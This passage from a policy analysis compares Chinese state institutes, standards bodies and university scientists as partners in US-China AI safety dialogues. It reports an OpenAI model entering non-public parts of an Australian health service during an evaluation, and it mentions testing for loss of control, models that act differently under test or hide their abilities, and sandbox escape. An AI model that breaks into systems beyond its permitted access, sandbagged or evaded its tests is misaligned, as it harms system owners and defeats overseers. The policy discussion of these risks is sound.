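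TC260 has links to CnAISDA even though it is not on the membership list. Zhou Bowen, another of CnAISDA's leaders, chairs TC260's Working Group 9, and Wei Kai is one of the working group's vice-chairs. A foreign institute that talks to CnAISDA can therefore reach two of the people who lead work on China's next AI safety standards. It is unclear whether they carry ideas between the two bodies, and no public document traces a TC260 draft to a CnAISDA meeting.

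CnAISDA lacks the resources to do much by itself. According to AI Frontiers, in October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website. An official of the state planning commission had publicly confirmed the government's backing, but CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government was unclear. AI Frontiers describes it as mainly a platform for engaging foreigners. It does not supervise anyone, although China's leaders had called in 2024 for an "AI safety supervision system" and many observers expected a national institute that would test advanced models.

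CnAISDA's output so far consists of texts and events. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for cooperation to keep AI from terrorists. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CnAISDA hosted panels on topics including systemic risks from AI agents and how to verify international agreements. CAICT's clearest contribution was the revised set of safety commitments that CnAISDA adopted that month.

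Because CnAISDA is a coalition, the government did not have to choose one of the institutes that had some claim to the role, but the arrangement makes joint work harder for foreign partners. A British evaluator that proposes a joint test to CnAISDA still has to find out whether CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory or Tsinghua will carry it out, and each answers to different superiors.

### AI enters the trade talks

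When official talks resumed in 2026, China assigned them to its trade negotiators. Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on September 20. A short Xinhua report, *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), ends by mentioning that they "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

The commerce ministry gave the session more prominence four days later. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, calling the session the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. The Geneva meeting had taken place more than two years earlier, so the session was the first only under that mechanism. It was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade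 and investment.

Neither report lists the people who accompanied the principals. MIIT or the CAC may have sent someone, and that person may have brought an adviser from CAICT or TC260. But the change of setting makes this harder to assume than it was for Geneva, where both agencies were known participants. The commerce ministry supervises none of the three bodies. A foreign expert who hopes to influence the official talks through CAICT would have to rely on MIIT to pass the message to another ministry's negotiators.

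Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026". It also called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to Stan. Xinhua used the term "artificial intelligence".

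On September 29 a Chinese spokesperson called the talks an "inter-governmental dialogue", according to the headline of Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That makes them Track I talks, which semi-official bodies could advise on but would not be parties to.

### The incident channel

The US proposed the channel. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent raised it with the Chinese delegation in New York, that the talks did not cover export controls on chips, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Less than a week later, Beijing had accepted the proposal, at least in principle.

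The governments have not publicly explained the channel's purpose in any detail. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on November 17 that public statements did not specify who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

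A case in the same article shows how hard it could be to define what an alert system should cover. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The developer was American and the affected system Australian, so China had no direct stake. Yet a model breaking into a foreign government's computers is arguably just the kind of incident that should trigger an alert, and a similar intrusion into a Chinese system could look deliberate.

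Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account connected to the state broadcaster CCTV, published its expectations for the November round of China-US AI talks in an article carried by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person involved in China's negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The account suggested that the two sides could agree on how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as serious loss of control; settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information; and give more countries a voice.

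The first two suggestions overlap with work that TC260 has already done. Version 2.0 of the Framework has a five-level method for grading risks, and the committee has published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to start from these texts or ask their drafters for help. CNCERT coordinates China's response to cyber incidents, so it would be a natural candidate to operate the channel. These are inferences from what the organisations do. Neither government has named an operator, and the channel could equally run between the offices of He Lifeng and Bessent.

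### Whether the November round met

There is no clear public record that the promised round took place as a separate meeting. On November 10 Bessent said that the coming Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models and to set up a direct alert channel. A week later the governments had still not announced a date for the round.

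Trump and Xi met on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on his remarks carried by AsiaOne, does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue, a list of participants or any progress on staffing the channel. On November 24 the business magazine Caixin published Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on what the dialogue should discuss next. Its photo caption still described the next round as set for November.

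The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, officials may have met without announcing it, or the round may have been delayed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, the next obvious occasion for an announcement. Until one of the governments publishes a list of participants, any claim that CAICT, CICIR or TC260 took part in the 2026 dialogue is a guess.

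### The record by body and forum

The table lists the best-documented appearances and the talks where a reader might expect to find one of the bodies but does not.

| Body | Forum | Role | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIR | Cybersecurity dialogue with CSIS, from 2009 | Co-host | Ten formal meetings, simulations, a joint statement |
| CICIR | Track II nuclear talks, Shanghai, March 2024 | Liu Chong took part | His article in a Chinese magazine |
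| CAICT | CnAISDA, from February 2025 | One of eight members | Safety commitments of July 2025 |
| CAICT | ITU-D | Sector Member | Paper introducing CAICT, submitted by China |
| TC260 | ISO/IEC committee on information security (SC 27) | China's counterpart committee | Technical contributions through the SAC |
| None listed | Geneva government talks, May 2024 | MIIT and the CAC attended | No joint statement |
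| None listed | Track II digital economy dialogue, October 2025 | Universities and trade associations attended | Joint recommendations |
| None named | AI session in the trade talks, September 2026 | He Lifeng led the Chinese side | Followed within days by agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel |

A blank is weaker evidence of absence than an entry is of attendance, because organisers often identify only the most senior people. When the Party's international department hosted a US-China political dialogue in Beijing on November 12, 2026, Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) named one participant, the department's head, Liu Haixing. It described the rest of the Chinese side as government departments, local governments, "think tanks, universities and civil society organizations". CICIR fits that description, but so do dozens of other institutes. It is also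 unclear which Chinese think tanks attended the Track 1.5 meeting on AI and trade in Beijing that August.

An attendance entry doesn't show how much influence an institute had. A CAICT vice president who speaks at a launch may have helped design the organisation or may only have accepted an invitation. An institute can also influence a meeting it doesn't attend. If MIIT's officials in Geneva read out a position that CAICT had drafted, CAICT had more influence there than at many conferences where it was on the programme.

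## How these bodies differ from university scientists

Attendance lists show who attended a meeting, but not how freely people spoke or who heard about it afterwards. Outsiders depend on what participants and analysts have written or told reporters to learn that. Their accounts suggest that Chinese academics are less independent of the state than many foreigners assume. Academics differ from staff at state think tanks and standards bodies more in what they know and which officials listen to them.

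Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are among the best known of the scientists' meetings. Senior researchers from China and the West met at Ditchley Park in England in 2023, and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The signatories of the group's "red lines" statements include Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang heads an AI institute.

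The Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue is mainly for specialists in foreign and defence policy. It began in October 2019, according to Brookings (2025). CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025) reports that nearly 40 people met in Munich in February 2025 and compared their understanding of more than 20 terms, including "existential risks". Michael Sellitto of Anthropic chaired a session on grading risks. At the next round, in Dubai that November, the two sides discussed what each means by "loss of control" and acted out a scenario in which AI systems behave inconsistently, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025).

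### Whom the speaker answers to

A CAICT engineer works for an institute of MIIT, and a CICIR researcher works for one with ties to the MSS. A Tsinghua professor does not answer to either ministry but may still do work for ministries. *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026), a joint text by CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation, mentions that CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, accepts research commissions from the foreign, science and finance ministries. Diamond and Schell report in a Hoover Institution volume on Chinese influence that both universities and think tanks need central approval of topics and foreign participants before hosting a dialogue in China.

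Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, told Perlez (2019), in *FBI Bars Some China Scholars From Visiting the U.S. Over Spying Fears*, that he cooperated with the foreign ministry's policy planning department and that a group under a Party organisation had helped him arrange a security conference. If a national security official came to his office, he said, he had "no way to kick them out". Good Authority, a political science website, replied that American professors also talk to their government, which is true, but they can usually refuse to.

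The practical difference is probably whose idea it is to attend a dialogue. A professor asks for permission to go, while a state institute can send its researcher. A foreigner who meets that researcher therefore has more reason to wonder what the institute wanted from the meeting.

### Freedom to depart from the official line

Professors seem to have somewhat more freedom. In the same interview, Zhu called China "by its nature, a police state", which a CICIR researcher would be very unlikely to say to an American newspaper. Liu Chong of CICIR was frank about disagreements with the Americans in his article on the 2024 nuclear talks in Shanghai, which Thomas published in English. He describes several in detail. One American scholar, for example, said the United States could accept vulnerability to a few Chinese warheads but not to dozens or hundreds. But Liu always puts the Americans on one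 side and "Chinese scholars" on the other, and he doesn't mention any Chinese participant who disagreed with the rest.

State institutes have sometimes departed further from the official line on AI than professors have. CICIR's call for joint Chinese and American leadership, for example, was less orthodox than the Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong's insistence on a role for developing countries. An institute close to the leadership may know that the line is about to change, while a professor who does not know this has good reason to keep to the current one. A departure from the line by CICIR may therefore be an early sign of policy, whereas a professor's may be a personal opinion.

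Both groups have become more cautious. Diamond and Schell found Track II talks in general less open and productive than they used to be. Han's *Beijing has impeded efforts to increase academic exchanges* quotes American officials who said that the MSS had publicly described academic exchanges as a form of foreign espionage, and that Chinese academics then withdrew from American programmes. The MSS, to which CICIR has ties, has thus made it harder for professors to meet foreign counterparts, as CICIR's own researchers regularly do.

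### Technical knowledge

The scientists who sign IDAIS statements probably know far more about how AI works than anyone at CICIR. But many university participants in AI dialogues are not scientists. According to an article on China-US Focus, most people in recent Track II talks on AI come from foreign policy and the military, and too few are technical experts or company representatives. A scholar of international relations at Tsinghua may know less about testing a chatbot than a CAICT engineer who does it every quarter.

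The best partner for a technical exchange depends on the kind of test. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Sheehan suggested several subjects for such exchanges, including how to evaluate loss of control, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build isolated environments that a model cannot escape (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). CAICT has published little of its own work on these problems. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory would be better partners because they have studied some of them directly.

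People without technical training can make progress on detailed questions if the organisers prepare well. A former senior American official told DefenseScoop that Chinese participants in one Track II series at first wanted to agree on broad principles. The Americans responded with role-playing exercises. In one exercise, an algorithm's mistake caused a weapon to kill a pilot from the other country, and the participants soon saw that nobody would believe it had been an accident. The talks then moved to standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. The official presented this as a lesson the Americans had taught, and a Chinese participant might tell the story differently.

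### Access to decision makers

CAICT and CICIR report to the government as part of their job, while university experts more often depend on personal connections, which can be strong. For example, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who spoke at the Munich round of the Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue, is honorary dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. According to the Asia Society, the foreign ministry lacks the capacity to assess AI risks itself and depends heavily on outside experts, including this institute. A foreigner who wants to influence Chinese diplomats may therefore do better with a Tsinghua professor than with CAICT, whose reports go to MIIT.

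American participants can seldom check what happens to their arguments after a meeting. The former official told DefenseScoop that people like him brief old colleagues in government "over a beer" and hope that the Chinese do the same. One participant was fairly confident that, without Track II talks, AI would not have been on the list of results from the Biden-Xi summit of November 2023. The participant said that officials on both sides needed time to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. This account is plausible, but the participant has a stake in the talks, and the account does not separate the influence of the Chinese participants from the Americans' influence.

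### Signing a joint text

University experts find it easier to sign joint texts. IDAIS scientists have endorsed specific limits on AI systems. Professors were also prominent in the Chinese delegation that agreed to the October 2025 digital economy recommendations published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. State institutes sign fewer joint texts, and these tend to be more general. For example, CAICT agreed on principles for open-source AI safety with the British Standards Institution and a UN agency.

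Foreigners would probably take an institute's signature as a sign of what its ministry thinks, so the ministry would want to check every word and might prefer that the institute sign nothing rather than a risky text. A professor's signature carries less of this risk because the government can disown it.

Officials from both countries worry about wording. After the 2024 Geneva talks, a Chinese commentator wrote in Geopolitechs that the American side seemed reluctant to use words such as "rules" or "standards" for global AI governance and preferred "consensus". Academics can use the stronger words in a text, but officials then have to decide whether they can accept them.

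### Sheehan's claim about power and engagement

Sheehan claims that the people best placed to engage with Americans often lack power, and that powerful people often don't have the experience or inclination to do so. He cautions that parts of his guide are informed speculation and that he has never been a diplomat.

The CAC has a direct line to Xi's chief of staff and writes the rules, but its work is mostly ideological and domestic. In the early 2010s it dealt extensively with American technology companies, which still hoped to enter the Chinese market. Sheehan knows of no comparable experience with foreign officials on technical or regulatory questions. Yao and Zhang, by contrast, are used to working with foreigners, but the Asia Society points out that neither has formal authority to negotiate.

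Chinese companies, like officials, can be reluctant to engage. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress in July 2026. Observers took this as a sign of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. The companies have knowledge that foreigners want but may fear trouble at home if they share it.

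The most powerful counterexample is Vice Premier He Lifeng, a Politburo member who regularly negotiates with the American treasury secretary. His talks in New York in September 2026 included AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). He used to run the state planning commission, which now coordinates AI policy across the government. Another is Wu Zhaohui, a former AI scientist who represented China at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 as a vice minister. China can evidently send powerful officials when the leadership wants results, although a trade negotiator will need specialists to explain how to test a model.

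Some professors also have more influence than their titles suggest. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University briefed the Politburo on AI in 2025. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who answered questions over dinner at the Munich round, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Sheehan writes that expert committees under the State Council's science ministry wrote principles whose language later influenced Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Americans who talk to Xue are therefore talking to someone who cannot negotiate for the government but whose advice reaches it.

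The creation of CnAISDA is evidence that Chinese AI experts had enough influence to make officials act but could not control what the officials did. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits leading Chinese thinkers with building it. Sheehan adds that safety-minded experts had urged the government to set up a single national institute. Agencies competed for months over which would own it, and the government finally chose an association of existing bodies instead.

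The Asia Society calls this problem an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in Washington as well as in China. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience of testing advanced models than any other American agency, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head after four days. Chinese officials could reasonably question whether American AI experts have any more power than their Chinese counterparts.

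Sheehan's claim is therefore largely right about formal authority but less so about influence. Because he says "often", a few exceptions do not refute it. The claim also helps explain why foreigners turn to semi-official bodies, which have varying amounts of experience and power. CICIR has long experience with Americans, and senior officials read its work, but it has no responsibility for AI rules. TC260 is close to the CAC, but its foreign contacts mostly concern technical standards.

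The Carnegie Endowment (2011) reported that scientists from China's nuclear establishment were always willing to join strategic talks, official or unofficial, even on contentious subjects. It attributed this to confidence in their own experts, which foreign help had built over time. TC260's engineers might also gain experience and become equally comfortable with such talks if foreigners keep inviting them.

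### One sentence from four speakers

Almost everyone in these talks would agree that humans must keep control of AI, but what a listener can infer from that statement depends on who says it and where.

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. When Yao signs such a statement, others may infer that he thinks the danger is real and has in mind a particular behaviour that a laboratory could test for. Since he is prominent and has kept his positions, they may also infer that the authorities tolerate this view, though this does not mean that any Chinese agency shares it.

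Security specialists may use the same words as university scientists but mean something different. In their joint text, CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue call for human control and "final decision authority" over military AI, and suggest slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages. They are worried that officers will trust AI too quickly, rather than that AI will escape human control.

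A CICIR essay uses the danger of losing control of AI to argue for cooperation between the two countries. A reader may infer that China's security specialists consider the subject suitable for talks between governments, but the essay reveals little about what Chinese companies will have to do. Its use of the International AI Safety Report is also weak evidence of special insight, because a text on CISS's website uses the same report to propose an agenda for the talks.

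The 2026 version of TC260's Framework, written mainly for Chinese developers and standards engineers, sets the goal that AI always remain under human control. A listener may infer that standards on agents' permissions and emergency controls are likely to follow. The goal is not a promise to foreigners, which TC260 could not make.

In Lima in November 2024, Chinese President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other governments can cite this statement to Beijing, whereas citing Yao's signature would be of little use. But the statement covers only that decision and does not address whether a chatbot company may release a model that deceives its testers.

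Xi's more general remarks are harder to interpret. Kimmel notes that Xi's July 2026 call for "secure and controllable" AI could refer to protecting users, or to protecting China's technology and national security from foreigners. A listener should therefore ask who is supposed to control the system. A scientist probably means its operators, while an official may also mean the state.

### Scripted positions

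A common objection to state bodies is that their staff recite positions. Santoro (2022), in *US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, recalls that early rounds of the unofficial nuclear talks were disorganised and that the Chinese side offered mainly "pre-cooked talking points". The experts then stopped debating the issues and spent time defining their terms. Building enough trust for substantive discussion took several years. Santoro adds that the talks eventually attracted more senior people, including Chinese military officers who dealt with nuclear weapons.

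This history suggests that scripted talks can become real ones, but that the change can take longer than AI policy allows. The improvement also did not last. According to CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, the US Defense Department spent about $5 million on these dialogues over 15 years. It stopped funding them in 2019 because Chinese participation was falling and Beijing would not agree to official talks.

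A prepared position still has some value, because foreigners learn from it what a ministry wants them to hear. Chinese participants also do not always stick to a script. The former official told DefenseScoop that in one discussion of acceptable error rates for weapons, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 percent. When the Americans objected, the Chinese official asked whether the cost was "one dead American". He may have been joking.

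### Intelligence collection

CICIR's ties to the MSS invite suspicion that its researchers collect intelligence. Some Americans in Track II talks assume that someone at every meeting is collecting it. The former official told DefenseScoop that this was acceptable because "we actually want to impart information", and that a report through intelligence channels would reach the Chinese government faster. If so, CICIR's ties to the ministry are partly an advantage.

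Americans also use dialogue to collect information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing. She said talking to the Chinese helps Washington see where their AI is going, what has failed and where they are vulnerable.

These replies are persuasive about messages that a foreigner wants to pass on, but not about information disclosed by accident. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that such talks could spread knowledge of how to build AI systems with offensive uses. This danger is greater with a skilled computer scientist than with a CICIR specialist on American politics, who may not recognize which information is valuable. Meeting only professors would not remove the danger, because Chinese law and politics give them little chance to refuse if the security services question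 them afterwards. The best protection is to decide before the meeting which subjects are off limits.

### Visas

A foreign host may also find it hard to bring Chinese state researchers to the United States. Perlez reported in 2019 that US authorities had cancelled or reviewed the visas of as many as 30 Chinese social scientists and policy experts within a year over suspected links to intelligence. The scholars she names worked at universities and at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a network of state institutes, and none worked at CICIR. Lu's *Calls made for ceasefire in 'visa war' targeting Chinese and US academics* likewise reports that FBI agents had questioned specialists from both universities and government think tanks.

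University scientists can still be refused entry to the United States. Caixin's *The Absurd Reality of Rejecting Foreign Scholars at the Border* (2026) reports that border officers in Seattle recently turned away about 20 Chinese scholars who held valid visas for academic conferences. CICIR's staff may well be refused more often because of the institute's ties, but no published data show whether they are.

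China also creates obstacles. In 2019 Michael Pillsbury, a defence scholar who had advised Donald Trump, missed a conference in Beijing because his visa did not arrive in time. He argued that the American cancellations only matched what China had long done to foreigners, according to WJCT's *Visas Are The Newest Weapon In U.S.-China Rivalry*.

Critics say the American restrictions exclude the wrong people. Susan Shirk of the University of California San Diego told Perlez that those affected were among the strongest Chinese advocates of good relations. The South China Morning Post's *No China-US cold war but visa freeze puts mutual insight on ice* makes the related argument that scholars with official ties were once an important source of insight about the United States for China's leaders. The ties that make an American officer suspicious of a visitor may therefore be a good reason to meet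 that person.

Organisers can often avoid visa problems by meeting in a third country, as the Tsinghua-Brookings group did in Munich and Dubai. Governments can also help when they approve of a project. In *Scholarly Recoupling*, Kennedy (2024) thanks the State Department and China's foreign ministry for processing scholars' visas quickly.

### How selective the accounts are

People who find a dialogue useful keep attending and are the ones reporters interview. Kimmel's small survey suggests how much this selection may matter. He asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people from Track II talks or AI safety work to rate 12 possible topics for official AI talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software.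 The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

Kimmel found most of these people through his own contacts, so the numbers cannot be generalised to either profession. Still, the difference is a reason to discount a participant's claim that a dialogue has worked. Organisers' reports should be read with similar caution, since CISS is unlikely to announce that a round went badly. Some Chinese participants do discuss in public whether the dialogues work. On a CISS podcast in May 2026, academics and an Alibaba researcher spent one segment on whether Track II is "merely talking".

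The evidence is thinnest for CAICT and TC260. Liu Chong of CICIR has described his own talks, but no CAICT engineer or TC260 drafter has published a comparable account of an AI safety dialogue. Much of what analysts say about state bodies as dialogue partners therefore comes from nuclear and cybersecurity talks, which were more secretive and often involved Chinese soldiers or strategists. An engineer comparing ways to test chatbots might well speak more openly than they did.

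### Choosing a partner

| Purpose | Most suitable partner | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Research on deception or loss of control | University and laboratory scientists | They cannot change the rules |
| A public statement of shared concerns | University scientists and policy centres | The government can disown it |
| Comparing tests of commercial models | CAICT | It depends on companies and its ministry |
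| Learning which standards are coming | TC260's experts | They work for many different employers |
| Reaching Chinese security officials | CICIR | Visitors must assume that it reports what they say |
| A commitment by China | Ministries or national leaders | They may lack technical knowledge |

A foreign organisation will usually need more than one of these groups to get a result. Suppose a British laboratory has developed a test to detect models that hide their abilities. Scientists in Shanghai could find its flaws, and CAICT could persuade Chinese companies to try it. TC260's experts could then judge whether it is precise enough for a standard. CICIR's researchers would add little to the test itself but might be able to reassure security officials that the British were not using it to steal Chinese models.

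Such a project would also need political approval. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who spoke at the October 2026 event, said an official dialogue matters even if it starts small, because it gives the Chinese side a "green light from the top". Scientists and state institutes can prepare ideas without this approval, but they are more likely to accept a foreigner's invitation once their superiors have clearly given permission.
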